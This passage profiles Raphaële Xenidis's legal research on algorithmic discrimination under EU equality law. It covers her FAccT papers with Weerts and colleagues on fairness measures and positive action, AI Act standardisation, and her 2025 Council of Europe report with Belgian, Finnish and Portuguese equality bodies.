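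Bartoletti and Xenidis (2022) took the duty of prevention further in their study for the Council of Europe. They submitted *Preliminary draft Council of Europe study on the impact of artificial intelligence* to the organisation's committees on gender equality and on anti-discrimination in October 2022. In the edition the Council published, they recommended that states oblige both providers and users of algorithms to "reasonably prevent" discrimination, and called for compulsory assessments of a system's effects on equality throughout its life.

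The wording is close to PROFILE's proposal, but the legal basis is different. Bartoletti and Xenidis relied on positive obligations, which are duties under the European Convention to actively protect people's rights as well as respect them. This avoids the question of who gave the instruction. But these obligations fall on states, so a private employer would have no new duty until its government passed a law.

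### Comedy, and her own account of her motives

During the fellowship, Xenidis gave more than 60 talks, training sessions and guest lectures to audiences that included judges, students and the general public. One was a comedy show, "All algorithms are bastards!", at the 2021 Edinburgh Festival Fringe. It was part of the Cabaret of Dangerous Ideas, and she counted it among PROFILE's public outreach.

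She comes closest to explaining her motives in the project description for PROFILE, where she wrote that her "ambition" was to advance legal research on AI and human rights and to "concretely inform" the response of society and policymakers. She does not explain there why she had moved from intersectionality to algorithms.

Her publications suggest that she recognised in profiling systems a problem she already knew from court cases, though this is an inference. The "Tuning" article begins its legal analysis with combined grounds, relies on several of the same judgments as her earlier work and cites her thesis. Practical reasons may also have mattered, such as the 2018 conference, her work with Senden and the availability of EU funding for research on a topical subject.

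## What has she worked on at Sciences Po, and with whom?

On 12 and 13 December 2022, five researchers met at the University of Edinburgh for "The Law is not a decision tree", a retreat Xenidis had organised as part of PROFILE. According to CORDIS, they wanted to compare what computer scientists mean by bias and fairness with what lawyers mean by discrimination and equality, and to write a paper together.

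Hilde Weerts and Mykola Pechenizkiy came from Eindhoven University of Technology, Fabien Tarissan from the French research organisation CNRS, and Henrik Palmer Olsen from the law faculty in Copenhagen. Xenidis had joined Sciences Po by the time they published the paper in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) combines computer scientists' work on the formulas developers use to measure unfairness, and the techniques for reducing it, with lawyers' work on the case law of the Court of Justice. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues thought that each profession expected too much of the other. Developers wanted to know what score a system needed to be lawful, and lawyers tended to overestimate what technical corrections could do.

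### Why no fairness measure settles a case

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women appear qualified from its records. One common measure, demographic parity, requires the firm's system to select the same share of each sex. Another, equalised odds, requires it to reject qualified men and women at the same rate, and to accept unqualified men and women at the same rate.

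A system that selected exactly those 60 men and 40 women would make no mistakes, by the firm's records. It would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity. A system that selected 50 of each would satisfy demographic parity, but only by rejecting at least ten men recorded as qualified and accepting at least ten women recorded as unqualified.

Weerts and colleagues explain that the choice between these measures depends on what one thinks of the records, and calculation cannot show whether that view is right. Using equalised odds means accepting the records as a fair description of the applicants. Demographic parity makes more sense if the records underrate women or reflect a past injustice that the firm ought not to repeat.

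The Court of Justice has not chosen a measure either, and it seldom relies on statistics. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation for dismissal. The Court did not think this showed that a considerably smaller share of women qualified. *Kalliri* (2017) concerned a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits. The Court found a disadvantage because the rule affected "far more women than men", but it set no threshold for later cases.

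The reasons for a gap matter as well as its size. *YS v NK* (2020) concerned a cut to large pensions, most of which belonged to men. Advocate General Kokott thought that men lost more because they still earned more and held more of the senior posts, and that the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen the existing inequality between the sexes. A formula that compares only the percentages would treat this cut the same as one that fell mainly on women.

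A firm can also satisfy a measure in a way the Court would reject. In the example, it could achieve demographic parity by selecting 40 men and 40 women, which would leave 20 men worse off and help no woman. Some automated corrections work this way, although *Cresco* requires a firm to raise the disadvantaged group to the level of the favoured one.

This is why Weerts and colleagues reject the idea that the law is a decision tree, with rules and exceptions that lead a developer to a definite answer. They advise developers to ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right, and who should bear the consequences of inequality. This is good advice, but a firm that follows it still won't know whether its system is lawful, and it has to choose a threshold long before a judge sees the case. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues, whose work the paper cites, also argued that fairness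 cannot be automated, but they proposed a measure designed to fit the Court's approach, and such a measure can be useful evidence even if it cannot decide the case.

### Where comparisons with human discrimination run out

The paper applies the law to well-known examples by looking for similar cases about decisions made by people. One example is a recruitment system that Amazon was developing in 2017, which marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's chess team. Amazon said it never used the system. A court could treat this as direct sex discrimination, as the Court of Justice did with pregnancy in *Dekker* (1990). If it thought the link with sex was looser here, it would treat the case as indirect discrimination, and Amazon could argue that the system predicted accurately. But Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs, so a system could appear accurate when tested against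 the company's past decisions by repeating their bias.

The comparison works because the system behaved much like a prejudiced recruiter. It is harder to find a human equivalent for the errors Buolamwini and Gebru found in face recognition software. Those errors arose mainly because the developers had used too few pictures of darker-skinned women. Weerts and colleagues suggest that poor performance could count as a restriction on access to a service. They rely on *Maniero* (2018), a case about scholarships in which the Court interpreted "access" to education broadly. A court could accept this argument, but it would be extending the law far beyond the facts of *Maniero*.

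In 2024, Xenidis returned to the limits of such comparisons in an article on the "analogy trap" in *Transnational Legal Theory*. Her project with Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi at Sciences Po is about new legal theories for the digital age.

### Is correcting a biased system positive action?

The same five researchers published a second paper at FAccT in 2024, about what happens when a firm tries to correct its system. If the firm in the example raises the women's scores, a rejected man may complain of sex discrimination. The firm could reply that the change was positive action, the legal term for measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground. EU law allows member states to adopt such measures but rarely requires them.

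This would be a risky defence, because the Court of Justice is strict about preferential treatment. In *Kalanke* (1995), an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man for a post as section manager because women were underrepresented at that level. The Court held that the rule behind the decision was unlawful because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let an employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a policy that let a university prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

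In *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues conclude that few automated corrections would pass these tests as positive action. A lower pass mark for women would probably fail. A firm might be able to treat two candidates as equally qualified if their scores were within 0.05 of each other, and then prefer the one from the underrepresented group, but someone would still have to consider each candidate's circumstances and have real power to change the result.

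But the authors think that many corrections are not positive action, because they only prevent discrimination. Calling them preferential treatment assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral. The paper's title refers to this assumption, which the authors find at three stages.

The first problem can be the data. A health system might use patients' past medical costs to predict how much care they need. If one ethnic group has had poor access to doctors, its costs will be low and the system will underestimate its needs. Predicting another measure, such as the number of chronic conditions, would correct the measurement error without giving the group a special advantage.

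A system may also predict less accurately for some groups than for others. The signs of heart disease can differ between women and men, so a model that takes sex into account may diagnose women better without becoming worse for men. Weerts and colleagues think this could be lawful. They distinguish it from adding points for one sex, and from using sex to set insurance premiums, which the Court rejected in *Test-Achats* (2011).

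An organisation with accurate predictions still has to decide how to use them. Austria's public employment service designed a system, which it called objective, to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It planned to give less support to those with the best prospects and those with the worst. Sweden uses similar predictions to give extra support to the people with the worst prospects.

A decision by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, supports the authors' view. In 2023 the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze had a duty to take measures.

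The argument is convincing where there is good evidence that the data are wrong. Often there is not, and the authors accept that one cannot tell from the data alone whether they are biased or accurately reflect an unequal society. In the example, the women may have had fewer opportunities to train for the job. If that explains part of the gap between 60 and 40, selecting equal numbers would do more than correct the firm's records, and could count as positive action after all.

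Weerts and colleagues also say that the line between preventing discrimination and positive action depends on the starting point one chooses, and may not be meaningful. They may be right, but as long as courts apply a stricter test to one than to the other, a firm needs to know which it is doing.

Their solution is a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It develops the proposal from PROFILE by requiring an organisation to justify what its system predicts, take account of differences in accuracy between groups, and justify how it acts on the results. They compare this to the duty to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers, under which an employer discriminates by failing to act.

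The Court has been reluctant to impose such duties on its own. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), it refused to require an employer to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. The new duty would therefore probably need legislation, and the authors hoped that the AI Act, then close to adoption, could provide a basis for it.

### Technical standards under the AI Act

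The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems in fields such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must check the systems' data for bias and manage risks to fundamental rights.

Much of the detail will come from technical standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting. A provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. The developers who wanted a number from the 2023 paper may therefore get one from a standard.

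In *Standardising Equality in the Algorithmic Society*, Xenidis and Miriam Fahimi set out a research agenda on how the making of standards will "affect, transform, contest and stabilise" ideas of equality. Rights are open to interpretation, but a standard has to turn them into something an engineer can carry out.

In her 2025 report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis described some of the practical problems. Most of the organisations on the drafting committee come from industry. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, takes part in the work, but the drafts are not public. It is also unclear which protected grounds providers will have to test for. If a member state prohibits discrimination based on social origin, but the standard covers only the six grounds in the EU directives, a provider could sell a recruitment system there without ever testing it for that bias.

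Xenidis also sees a conflict between the AI Act, which requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", and equality law, which is concerned with harm to actual people. An applicant whom a system rejects because of her ethnic origin has a claim even if the system's overall error rate is very low. Xenidis stresses that the presumption of compliance applies only to the AI Act, so a firm that meets the standards can still lose a discrimination case. She is less sure how the standards will affect the burden of proof, since a judge might give a certificate more weight than it deserves.

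### The report with three equality bodies

The Council of Europe published the report in December 2025. Xenidis wrote it with help from three equality bodies: Unia in Belgium, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman in Finland, and the Commission for Citizenship and Gender Equality in Portugal. Experts from the three countries gave interviews in late 2024 and early 2025. The report is mainly about public administration, whereas much of her earlier work was about recruitment and advertising. A Council of Europe news item from January 2026, *Gaps and policies in AI- and algorithm-driven discrimination in Europe*, describes an online launch for the report and companion policy guidelines for equality bodies.

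The most basic gap Xenidis found is a lack of information. Nobody has a full list of the systems that public authorities use, so equality bodies often depend on journalists and campaigners to find them. When French campaigners asked the family benefits agency about the system that scores recipients for risk of fraud or error, the agency released code only for earlier versions and blacked out parts of the lists of variables. Finland does better because its authorities must say on their websites when they automate decisions, and its ombudsman can require them to answer questions.

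People who suspect discrimination have even less evidence. Colleagues can compare their pay or treatment, but benefit claimants whom a computer has marked as suspicious do not usually know one another. Xenidis calls this isolation "epistemic fragmentation", a term she borrows from the researchers Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl. Without comparisons, claimants can hardly gather the initial facts that shift the burden of proof. The proposed AI liability directive would have helped a little, but the Commission has withdrawn it.

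She also warned that companies might "de-risk" their systems on paper. A provider in a high-risk field can declare that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The provider must document and register this assessment, but the authorities do not have to check it. Providers cannot use this exemption for systems that profile people in these fields, which always count as high-risk. Some older systems may fall outside the Act altogether, because a program that applies fixed rules may not meet the legal definition of AI, though it can discriminate just as effectively.

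The report ends with recommendations for each country, which draw on work by three national consultants, Ine van Zeeland, Emeline Banzuzi and Eduardo dos Santos. It recommends that all three countries set up a public register of the systems their authorities use and adopt a common method for assessing effects on equality. Portugal's more immediate problem is that it named 14 authorities to protect fundamental rights under the AI Act but left out its equality bodies and its Ombudsperson.

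The boldest recommendation is that Belgian law should presume an algorithm is biased and leave the organisation using it to prove otherwise. In training slides from 2025, Xenidis put forward a similar idea under the words "No neutrality: reversing legal presumptions". The Belgian proposal goes further than *Danfoss*, where the burden of proof shifted only after the women had shown a difference in average pay. Requiring no such evidence would help claimants much more, but it would also make organisations defend systems that had done no harm.

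Xenidis suggests that before public authorities adopt a system to save money, they should add up the cost of testing it, training staff and dealing with complaints. If the system is then too expensive or too risky, they should not use it.

The project has continued since the report. In April 2026, equality bodies and experts tested a method for assessing cases of algorithmic discrimination, and the final version was due that September, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026).

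### Can the AI Act fill the gaps?

Xenidis has been cautious about the EU's new rules from the start. In *European law and algorithmic bias* (2024), she credited the EU with a pioneering strategy but thought it still had a long way to go. She wanted more investment in understanding how algorithmic systems work, so that designers and users could prevent and correct discrimination.

Konstantinos Lamprinoudis, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, puts more weight on what the AI Act adds. In *It Takes (At Least) Two to Tango* (2025), he argues that the Act complements equality law by banning some systems that are prone to discriminate, setting requirements that reduce the risk in others, and helping the people affected to seek legal protection. He presents this as a response to the widespread view that existing law is ill-suited to algorithmic discrimination, and his summary of the argument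 does not single out Xenidis.

They disagree less than this suggests, because Xenidis also expects the Act to make more information public and to give some equality bodies access to providers' documents. Her doubts are mostly about enforcement, which relates to Lamprinoudis's third point. For example, people can complain to the authorities that supervise the market, but the Act does not oblige those authorities to investigate.

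His second point is weaker for now. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until December 2027, a jobseeker who suspects a recruitment system of discrimination will have to rely mainly on equality law and data protection law, and will face the problems of proof that Xenidis describes.

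Xenidis noted in her report that there were still very few cases of algorithmic discrimination, and that people often brought them as data protection cases. Lamprinoudis took up the same subject in "The courts have spoken", a study of court rulings that Leiden University's page *Konstantinos Lamprinoudis* lists among his 2026 publications.

Two rulings from 2020 show the difference. A court in Bologna applied equality law to the food delivery company Deliveroo, whose system lowered riders' rankings if they missed a booked shift, even if they were on strike. The court found that this indirectly discriminated against riders who took part in union action. A court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud that it had applied only in poorer neighbourhoods. The judges saw a risk of bias but decided the case on the right to private life, because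 the government had kept the system's workings too secret for them to examine that risk.

Lamprinoudis welcomes the use of data protection law when judges also consider discrimination, as they did in The Hague. He thinks judges who treat the case as a purely technical question about data overlook the stigma and disadvantage that equality law exists to address. Xenidis takes a similar view. The SyRI ruling protected everyone in the neighbourhoods concerned, but it did not decide whether the system had discriminated against any of them.
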